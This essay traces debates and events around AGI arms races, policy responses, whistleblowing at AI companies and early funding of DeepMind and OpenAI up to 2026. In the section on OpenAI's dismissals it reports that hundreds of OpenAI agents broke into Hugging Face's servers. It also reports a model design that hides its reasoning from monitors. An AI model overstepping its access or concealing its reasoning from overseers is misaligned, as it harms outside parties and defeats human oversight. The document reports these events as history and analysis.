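A small lead in AI might be worth much more than a lead in nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, with gaps of three to eight years. If an intelligence explosion packed many generations of technology into a few months, a country with a lead of that size could disarm its nuclear-armed rivals, which gives every country a strong reason to race. But an unsafe AI endangers everyone, including the country that builds it, whereas an unused bomb harms nobody. Shulman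 and Armstrong concluded that countries had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons.

They also expected an AI treaty to be harder to enforce than a nuclear one. Inspectors would have no uranium plants to look for, so they would need to monitor researchers and computers extremely intrusively. A country that broke an AI treaty and succeeded might also be strong enough to ignore the punishment that a nuclear violator could expect. Shulman and Armstrong hoped that whoever got an early advantage from AI might use it to enforce safety rules and then go slowly, but that helps only if somebody has already won the race without a disaster. The first commenter on their summary asked whether a race between companies also deserved attention, and mentioned IBM.

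The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser quoted in *Elites and AI* (2013), compared the position of the United States and China to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory in which two sides each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Some invented numbers make the structure clear. Suppose each country values winning at 1, and values a disaster or its rival's victory at 0. If both go slowly, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent and either is equally likely to win. If only one hurries, the risk is 30 per cent, and barring disaster the hurrying country wins nine times out of ten. If both hurry, the risk is 40 per cent and their chances are equal again. Each country's expected payoff is then:

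| | Rival goes slowly | Rival hurries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go slowly | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Hurry | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |

Hurrying pays better whatever the rival does, so both hurry and get 0.30 each, though they could have had 0.45.

Now suppose somebody convinces both governments that the risk is 60 per cent if one hurries and 80 per cent if both do:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival hurries |
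| --- | --- | --- |
| Go slowly | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Hurry | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |

Each country would now rather go slowly, provided it expects the other to do the same. If it expects the other to hurry, it still hurries. A warning can therefore bring restraint, but only if both governments believe that hurrying is very dangerous and each can check what the other is doing. A warning that convinces them only of AGI's power leaves them in the first table. (Robin Hanson thought Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, but didn't say why.)

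### How officials had coped before

In 2012 Muehlhauser had asked whether Eric Drexler's dealings with Washington held any lessons. Drexler had popularised the idea of machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves, and he and several others expected a crash programme to develop them. Instead, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. He justified the first investment, which *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* puts at $500 million, by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman's question about arranging atoms "the way we want them". Drexler later complained in an open letter to the President that resources had gone to short-term work instead of machines with moving molecular parts.

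Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2014) that there was widespread hostility, especially among Washington's nanotechnology leaders, when a federal review considered in 2006 whether his ideas were feasible. He said there was pressure first to prevent the study and then to get a negative result. The reviewers found no fundamental problem with his analysis but said that such analysis couldn't be conclusive. This is Drexler's account. A reader commenting on an article in The New Atlantis objected that the usual story, in which chemists and materials scientists hijacked a programme based on Drexler's vision, is too simple.

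Even on a less partisan reading, the government adopted the name and the hopeful part of the idea, then gave the money to people who had little interest in the rest. That counts against the fear that a warned government will rush to build the most dangerous version of a technology, but it doesn't support the hope that one will take precautions. The comparison with AI is limited, because by 2023 anyone could show officials a chatbot, while nobody had a molecular factory to show them.

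In 2013, Muehlhauser asked more broadly whether the world's "elites", meaning its leading decision-makers, would handle AI well without special efforts by people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He first set out a hopeful argument, whose structure he owed to Shulman. Under this argument, AI progress is mostly smooth, so visible signs will appear before human-level AI arrives. Leaders who see the signs will take precautions, as they did with asteroids, because their own lives are at stake. Those precautions will be good enough, partly because early AIs can help make later ones safe.

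He doubted every step. He put the chance that there would be no visible signs at more than 10 per cent, believed that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their precautions to be inadequate.

Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell researcher, looked for evidence in past crises, and MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) gives the first results. Sinick and Muehlhauser listed six ways in which a case could resemble AGI, such as uncertain timing, a need for international cooperation, and a personal incentive for policy-makers to solve the problem. Climate change was a poor match on the last point, because most of the harm would fall on poor people in poor countries. The 2008 financial crisis was a closer match. It hurt people in power, yet they ignored warnings about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks.

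Sinick suggested that the second failure could easily recur with AI. People who think the risk is large will act to save their own lives, but those who think it is small will agree that somebody should deal with it and leave it to others. If so, a warning may not change much unless it convinces people that the risk is large.

MIRI concluded that the crisis gave "some small reason to be concerned". That caution seems about right, since the study was shallow and relied mainly on one book about the crisis. Sinick also thought that leaders had made many poor decisions in the Cuban missile crisis, even though they had every reason to be careful. The response to ozone-damaging chemicals looked more encouraging, since policy-makers may have acted surprisingly fast.

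Even Sinick did not think this settled the matter. He remained optimistic and pointed out that countries had used only two nuclear weapons in war out of the many thousands they had built. Paul Christiano was hopeful because he expected people to face each problem of controlling AI after solving slightly easier ones, and companies to have a commercial reason to solve it. Muehlhauser's own answer was "probably not". Wei Dai expected AI and the methods for controlling it to advance together for a while, until leaders began a "last-minute scramble" to slow things down, probably too late.

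### Calls for a national AGI project

The West Point argument reached Congress in 2024. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on AGI that circulated widely in Washington. *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the essays, argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that the free world's survival is at stake in the race with China. It also raises the question of whether humanity will avoid destroying itself along the way, so a reader could take from it the community's old warning about both power and self-destruction, or only the part about power.

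On 19 November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published an annual report with 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with a role for the Pentagon. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. It gave no specific investment plan. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power.

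Some members of the effective altruism movement, which overlapped heavily with LessWrong, were distraught and blamed their own side, since so many influential people had read Aschenbrenner. They may have overestimated their influence. A commission created to study competition with China would probably have noticed AGI without help once American companies were openly trying to build it. But its words closely match the reaction that Chalmers had described fourteen years earlier, and few people in Washington were defending restraint at the time. The following February, Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners and found a bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little intention in Congress or the Trump administration to regulate much.

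People who took the danger seriously disagreed about whether the government should take over AGI development. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall (2025), who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, said that the United States might have only three years to act and that legislators were unprepared. He wanted export controls and military use of AI, but also diplomacy with China, more transparency between companies and government, and nationalisation if necessary. Nationalising is attractive because a single project can slow down without losing to a domestic rival, although it would still have to worry about a foreign one.

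*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes the opposing case that a country can win a race and be stronger than its rival, but still be worse off than if it had never started one. It argues that if the United States tried to build an AI to dominate everyone else, China might sabotage the effort, start a similar project, or in an extreme case attack before the AI was ready. A public AI Manhattan Project would therefore be more provocative than companies selling chatbots, though perhaps less so than a secret one that China discovered through spies. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest risk comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments might misjudge how close a rival was.

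Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, objected to secrecy in particular. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) argues that secrecy would make people more likely to lose control of the AI and would concentrate power in too few hands. LessWrong members had made the same objections to the Singularity Institute's plan, and these objections apply more strongly to a project backed by a military.

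The nearest thing to the commission's proposal was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The executive order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission was meant to use AI for scientific research at the Department of Energy's laboratories, not to build AGI. The military had not confiscated anything by December 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* quotes a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that governments would probably have more resources than any private company once they got serious about superhuman AI, but in 2026 companies still ran all the known leading projects. Nobody can rule out a secret government project, but it would need enormous numbers of specialised chips and many of the same few thousand researchers, which would make it harder to hide than anything the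 community imagined in 2011.

### MIRI goes public

MIRI avoided politics for most of these years. At the start of 2013 Muehlhauser shifted its focus from strategy to technical research, as he told Karnofsky and others in a conversation that Open Philanthropy published. A decade later its leaders no longer expected anybody to finish that research in time. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new AI models, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, to get the major governments to agree to a halt.

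Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller published in September 2025. They argue that companies train modern AI rather than design it, so nobody can choose its goals precisely, and that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would kill everyone. The title is aimed at the West Point cadets' reasoning. If any superintelligence kills everybody, nobody wins the race, whether an American or a Chinese laboratory builds it. In terms of the invented payoffs, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to move from the first table to the second, or to an even grimmer one in which hurrying is worth nothing.

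In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to rely on an agreement that fails if one small group defects. The new plan needs an agreement very like that, but by then he no longer believed in the alternative, which was for a small team to build a Friendly AI first. The technology had also changed. Yudkowsky, and later Shulman and Armstrong, had assumed that AI had no equivalent of enriched uranium, but the leading models now depend on large data centres full of advanced chips, which very few companies can make and which inspectors could count.

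How long this would work depends on how many chips a dangerous AI needs, and researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore suggest a very low limit of around eight of the best chips of 2024, above which owners would have to accept international monitoring. Running a large open model such as Kimi K3 takes far more chips than that, so the limit would also cover people who only want to use one. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to outlaw the publication of research that makes AI more efficient. MIRI had started out by withholding a few of its own results so that rivals couldn't use them, and it now wanted a legal ban that applied to everyone.

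MIRI's governance researchers described a more gradual route in 2025. Countries would first build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They might then use it to halt development until they were confident that resuming was safe, which could take decades. An off switch is easier to agree to than a halt, because governments that disagree about the danger can all want the option of stopping later. It would still involve most of the inspections that Shulman and Armstrong thought would be very hard to arrange.

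### Washington in 2026

A year after the book, the White House began to act, though not consistently. On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Fifteen days later he and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

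An executive order issued the same day as the accord directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" whenever they meant AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). The government had adopted the futurists' word and given it a much tamer meaning, as it had with nanotechnology. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Washington Examiner, October 2026) reports that Trump also set up a task force of that name in October under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The official in charge of restraining AGI developers therefore also oversees the National Security Agency, which people on LessWrong had once suspected of wanting to build AGI itself.

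Congress was considering stronger measures but had passed none of them by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compared three proposals, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it that week, they wouldn't have applied until mid-2028.

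The 2011 post was right that the public would eventually take AGI seriously but wrong about what would follow, since hostility hadn't stopped the leading projects. The fear that warnings would make governments race was more accurate, since the commission called for a race and officials kept citing China as a reason to limit regulation. But governments mostly encouraged private companies that were already racing for their own reasons and probably would have raced without any warning from LessWrong.

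Publicity also contributed to restraint, though it is hard to tell how much. The accord came a year after Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but in the same month that several AI companies' chief executives called for a slowdown, and by then officials could see for themselves what the systems could do. The officials' response looks much like Dai's last-minute scramble. It also fits Muehlhauser's doubt that leaders would do enough even with plenty of warning, because the accord is voluntary and came years after the visible signs.

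China's leaders were hearing similar warnings. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, said that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The news site ifeng reported that month, in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, that China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and new safety standards. Trump told reporters the same month that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Both governments had now heard that AGI might be catastrophic, but no treaty let either one check whether the other was slowing down.

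## Whistleblowing as a check on secret projects

Laws and treaties restrain only projects that outsiders know about. If a military or intelligence agency were building AGI in secret, legislators and foreign inspectors might never hear of it, but the people working on it would know. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a huge number of secret documents about government surveillance. Joshua Fox, who had argued with Yudkowsky that January about imperfect safety measures, thought AGI researchers should be ready to do something similar.

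### Fox's pledge

In *Snowdenizing UFAI* (2013), Fox named the American defence and intelligence agencies as leading candidates to build AGI, because they could pay for it and hire some of the best people. He expected their managers to ignore or silence employees who warned internally of the danger of unfriendly AI (UFAI). He therefore drafted a pledge for AGI researchers to "fight unsafe AGI development in whatever way I can", which could mean arguing inside the organisation, working with allies outside it or telling the public.

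Fox didn't expect most of the benefit to come from leaks. Suppose managers know that many AGI researchers have promised to speak out. They can't tell which recruits would keep the promise, so they vet everybody for longer, turn down some good candidates and let fewer people see each file. The project slows down even if nobody ever leaks. Fox's example was that after Snowden the intelligence agencies began to require two people to work together whenever they opened sensitive files. (One commenter pointed out that WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked government documents, had been meant to have this effect.)

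The new rules are good evidence that managers react to a leak, but weaker evidence that a pledge alone would worry anyone, because Snowden had actually taken the documents. Another commenter compared the pledge to a vow of sexual abstinence, which people break because they don't know their future selves well enough to promise. Fox agreed, but thought the pledge would still threaten managers because their project would depend on every staff member continuing to break it.

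### Who would be left on the project

Several people thought employers would avoid anyone who signed the pledge. One joked that a secretive agency should be the pledge's biggest supporter, since it would give the agency a list of people not to hire. Another thought the pledge would mainly reduce the proportion of people on a government project who cared about Friendliness at all.

Suppose there are 100 capable researchers, of whom 30 are worried about unfriendly AI, and 20 of those 30 sign. If the project excludes the 20, it can choose from 80 people, of whom 10 are worried. The share who are worried falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent, and the 10 who remain were unwilling to sign.

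Excluding people can also slow the project. If it would otherwise have employed all 100, and progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the work takes 25 per cent longer with 80. But a project that needs only 50 people can hire them from the remaining 80 without delay, unless the people it turned away were the best ones. Fox was relying on that exception. As he understood Yudkowsky, only a handful of people were good enough to make progress on AGI, so a project that lost a few of them might not succeed at all. He conceded that this would change as computers improved and ordinary scientists became able to do the work.

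The commenter who raised the objection conceded that the pledge might work if nearly everyone signed, because employers would then have nobody else to hire, but saw no way to get that much agreement. Fox replied that a well-known attitude among researchers would be enough, without a formal pledge, and he thought that being part of MIRI's circle already made someone partly suspect. Relying on an attitude rather than a pledge makes the blacklist harder to draw up, though an employer that suspects MIRI's whole circle would also turn away worried people who did not intend to leak anything.

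Others doubted that governments would run short of talent. One said tyrants had always found enough professionals with dubious morals. Fox answered that Nazi Germany had driven out Jewish scientists, some of whom then worked for the Allies, and that the few top physicists who stayed weren't enough to build a bomb. He also suggested that the cleverest people tend to be rule-breakers, like Alan Turing and Richard Feynman, but when asked for evidence, he admitted he had only a general impression.

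When someone remarked that governments often give projects to incompetent people and the projects fail, Fox said this was exactly what he wanted, as long as an unsafe project didn't get close enough to success for its failure to be catastrophic. That condition is a serious problem for his plan, because if suspicion drives the best people away from a superb team, it may leave a middling one, which Wei Dai considered the most dangerous kind.

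### What a leak would do

Leaks were rare. One commenter cited a figure of five million Americans with high security clearances, including 500,000 outside contractors, and guessed that there had been only ten or twenty leaks for ethical reasons in two decades. Even twenty leaks would be one a year among five million people, and at that rate a project with 5,000 staff would expect one leak every thousand years. People who thought their project might kill everyone would presumably leak more often than people who handled routine files, but they would have to leak a hundred times as often for the project to expect one leak in a decade.

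Fox replied that managers worry about leaks whether or not they should, and that bureaucracies always respond to a scandal with too many new rules. This is a claim about how managers behave, so the low rate of leaks doesn't refute it, but managers whose project went decades without a leak would probably relax.

The commenters also disagreed about whether a leak would help. Snowden's revelations hadn't ended mass surveillance, and one commenter expected a government whose AGI project became public to hide the project better and speed it up, fearing that it had lost part of its lead. Under *Snowdenizing UFAI* on the original site, another added that exposing one unsafe project might prompt others, and that anyone powerful enough to start one was unlikely to stop because of a leak. Fox repeated that he was interested in the suspicion rather than the leaks. But the two are connected, since managers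 who expected a leak to bring them more money and staff would have less reason to fear one.

Leaks could also harm careful projects, and leaked information can't be taken back. Fox acknowledged that a habit of leaking could endanger Yudkowsky's plan to keep MIRI's ideas about building AGI private. He thought a truly ethical researcher would expose unsafe projects and leave safer ones alone. But the researcher would have to judge correctly which projects are unsafe, and Dai had feared that even a team of experts might get that wrong.

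Suspicion could also shift the lead between countries. If managers in one country distrusted their researchers more than managers elsewhere did, that country's projects would fall behind, and its researchers might decide that their scruples achieved nothing. Fox answered that the AGI community was still tiny, so norms established in 2013 might persist as it grew.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In arguing for going public, Fox assumed that large organisations ignore internal warnings. One commenter offered the Manhattan Project as a counterexample. Before testing a bomb, its physicists investigated whether a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air and kill everyone on Earth, and satisfied themselves that it wouldn't. The commenter thought people in bureaucracies were more careful about dangers that could kill them, and worried more that an AGI project would neglect the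 interests of everyone outside it.

Someone then asked how high the probability would have had to be for the government to stop. One person answered that it was probably between 1 and 10 per cent, which they called "insanely high", but doubted that anybody would have presented the decision to the generals as a percentage. Instead, the physicists would have said they had a technical problem to rule out before a full-scale test, and the general in charge would have told them to hurry. If they had eventually reported that the test was too dangerous, he would have accepted this after some resistance, because he couldn't check the physics himself.

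The questioner was unconvinced, and argued that if the calculation had given 0.95 per cent, the government would have gone ahead and removed anyone who kept protesting. A little evidence suggests that the scientists' own limit was much lower. Arthur Compton, who directed part of the project, told the novelist Pearl Buck years later that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, though the physicist Hans Bethe disputed that story. The danger turned out not to exist, so neither limit was tested.

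The disagreement matters for whistleblowing because managers have to heed experts only when the experts agree. If every physicist had called the test too dangerous, nobody would have needed to leak anything. AI researchers disagree widely about the danger, so managers can follow the more optimistic ones, and the rest may have no option left but to warn the public.

The questioner also imagined ten competing governments that each accepted an independent 9 per cent risk of extinction, and put the total risk at 90 per cent. Independent risks can't simply be added. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.91¹⁰, or about 39 per cent, so the chance of extinction is about 61 per cent. Another commenter objected that the first superintelligent AI, whether Friendly or not, would prevent the next group from launching its own, so only the risk taken by the first project mattered.

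That reply is right if the first AI prevents everyone else from building another, because the total risk is then 9 per cent. If it can't, the other nine risks remain and the total is 61 per cent. Even if the first AI does prevent others, 9 per cent may be too low, because the project that finishes first may have got ahead by cutting its precautions, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

### Warnings from company staff

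Fox had said that his plan applied to companies as well as governments, and companies ended up building the leading systems. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. Fox had instead wanted researchers to promise to speak out.

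Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. Some feared retaliation "given the history of such cases across the industry", according to The Verge Today. Two months earlier, OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

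Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped to organise the letter, had left OpenAI that spring. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the threat to former employees' shares became public, OpenAI withdrew it. In the 2013 thread, a reader without the skills to work on AGI had suggested a different pledge, to support people financially if they suffered for exposing a dangerous project. Fox liked the idea, and Kokotajlo's case shows why somebody might need that support.

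Meanwhile OpenAI was losing many of its worried researchers. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. By his count, about 30 people had worked on AGI safety there and about 16 remained, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. The 2013 objectors had predicted that the worried share of a project's staff would fall, but they expected this to happen because employers would keep such people out. Kokotajlo instead described researchers "individually giving up". Two of the most senior, Jan Leike and John Schulman, moved to Anthropic, a competing AGI project.

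California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects some of these employees. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. The act doesn't give the same protection to someone who talks to a journalist or an outside safety researcher. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would forbid retaliation nationwide and let employees complain to the Department of Labor. Neither measure would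 much help someone on a classified military project, where telling the public can be a crime.

The most influential warning came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who leaked nothing. He had once belonged to London's "rationalist" community, as people in LessWrong's circle call themselves, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that people at OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that he rejects the word "whistleblower" because he was only repeating in public what researchers say to one another. Within days, the leaders of rival AI companies had agreed that development should slow down.

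Colleagues openly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and senators as politically far apart as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders expressed alarm, as International Business Times reported in *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify and urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

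This is weak evidence against the prediction that exposure would only make developers hurry, because Coxon revealed what researchers believed about companies already known to be trying to build superintelligence. A leak that a rival government was secretly close to AGI might still make developers hurry, as the 2013 commenters feared.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Their case comes the closest so far to a test of Fox's mechanism, because it began with a company suspecting its own staff.

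In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, examine internal records of the attack, and made Tomek Korbak its technical contact. Another researcher, Mikita Balesni, also worked on the investigation and was separately trying to persuade AI companies not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning from the people who monitor it. He says that OpenAI allowed him to discuss this with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

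On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's investigators began looking for the source. They suspected Greenblatt and asked Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, another Wall Street Journal reprint. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

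OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. In the statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also mentioned a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described, but didn't explain it.

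The researchers called these reasons a pretext. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said the stated reason in her case was opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work and said she had asked the company to remove that access. OpenAI later said the access itself wasn't the problem. Outsiders can't settle the dispute unless the company discloses the further breach. METR declined to comment.

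Whoever is right, Fox correctly predicted that managers who feared leaks would become suspicious of their own researchers. OpenAI spent part of September questioning staff, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Fox hoped such suspicion would slow AGI development, but in this case it fell on people who were trying to make AI safer, and there is no sign that it delayed a new model. The objectors' prediction was closer to what happened, though they expected such researchers to be screened out before hiring, and OpenAI removed them afterward.

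The companies haven't excluded everyone who speaks up. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes Wang's estimate that she and the 1,385 others who signed that summer's open letter on slowing AI development made up 8 to 10 per cent of staff at the leading companies. Firing them all would hurt the companies far more than firing three. The letter was easier to sign than Fox's pledge because it asked governments to act and didn't commit anyone to reveal secrets, but it shows that worried researchers can become too numerous for employers to avoid.

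The Astra report is also relevant to the fear that exposing one unsafe project might lead to others. If the report was accurate, the public learned from it that a leading company had made its AI harder to monitor, and competitors learned that doing so could make a model more powerful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused, but he also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody could monitor.

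In their parting letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Around the same time, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees, which could let METR learn of a danger without anyone leaking it. The agreement excludes the designs of Anthropic's models, the same kind of information that OpenAI had suspected its researchers of sharing.

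## Whether contact with AGI companies restrained them or sped them up

METR's access to Anthropic is close to what Tallinn and Armstrong had hoped for when they argued for winning over AGI developers. But by 2026 people from their circle had also helped to fund DeepMind, encouraged the founders of OpenAI and started Anthropic, and these companies were making the most capable AI systems in the world. Critics concluded that the people most afraid of a race to AGI had supplied it with money, talent and a motive. Defenders answered that somebody would have built such companies anyway, and that because of the contact they have safety teams and leaders who admit the danger. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the contact, so the evidence has to come from how easily somebody else could have replaced each contribution.

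### DeepMind's first investors

Shane Legg was part of this community before DeepMind existed. He had worked for Goertzel around 2000, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian affiliate gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work on machine superintelligence. Hassabis, whom he met at University College London, had been a chess prodigy and a computer game designer before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. Both men spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, when they were looking for money.

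DeepMind's founders had Peter Thiel in mind as an investor. According to LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced them at Thiel's house. Hassabis had decided to talk about chess there instead of pitching a company. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), he told Thiel that the best players understood the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces are worth the same. Thiel invited the founders back to explain their plans, and his fund put in £1.4 million, DeepMind's first major investment.

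This is the best single piece of evidence that the community sped up AGI companies, because the money would have been hard to replace. Legg later told Metz that DeepMind had needed an investor contrarian enough to ignore the professors, who would all have advised against funding AGI. Yudkowsky knew one of the few such investors there were in 2010.

Tallinn invested later, in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds, and joined its board. He had been a sceptic until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He wanted his investments to "displace money that doesn't care". But a company can buy the same computers with anybody's money, so worried investors make it safer only by using their position to ask for something that other investors wouldn't.

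Tallinn also had a reason to want more AGI companies of the right kind. As he and Karnofsky recorded, he told Karnofsky in 2011 that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of between two and five. Someone who thinks this way would see a new company with careful founders as a gain, while someone concerned mainly about a race to build AGI would see it as another competitor.

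Musk also bought DeepMind shares. He said he wanted to stay informed about AI's progress, according to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017). He became frightened by what he learned and later started a rival in response.

### The sale to Google and the ethics board

DeepMind worked quietly for three years. In December 2013 it published a paper on a program that learned to play seven Atari games from only the pixels and the score. The program beat earlier methods at six of the games and a human expert at three. Google bought the company the following month for a reported $400 million to $650 million.

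DeepMind's founders had set conditions for the sale to Google. The news site The Information reported at the time that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board, and later accounts add a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology. Facebook had also wanted to buy the company but, according to Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), would not accept such a board. Few start-ups make demands like these of a buyer. Tallinn's fund held only about 1 per cent of the shares, so he could not have imposed them. Either contact with people worried about AI had influenced the founders, or they were already worried themselves, as Legg certainly was.

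As far as outsiders can tell, the board restrained nothing. Google never published its members' names. Musk hosted a meeting of the board at SpaceX's headquarters in August 2015, and by most later accounts it was the only one. Four months later, he announced OpenAI.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for legal independence, because they didn't want one corporation to control AGI. Google ended the talks in 2021, as Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, and had a council of mostly senior Google executives oversee the most sensitive work. In February 2025 Google also dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons. The founders could bargain over conditions before they sold the company, but once Google owned it, Google could decide how far to honor them.

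### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Testifying in 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk said he helped found it after an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He said that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on "an open-source nonprofit", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. This is Musk's version of a private argument, told in a case he was trying to win, but his emails from the time are consistent with a fear of Google.

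Sam Altman came to the subject partly through the community. In early 2015 he published two blog posts on the dangers of superhuman machine intelligence. In them he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. All three had taken part in the conversation with Yudkowsky in October 2013.

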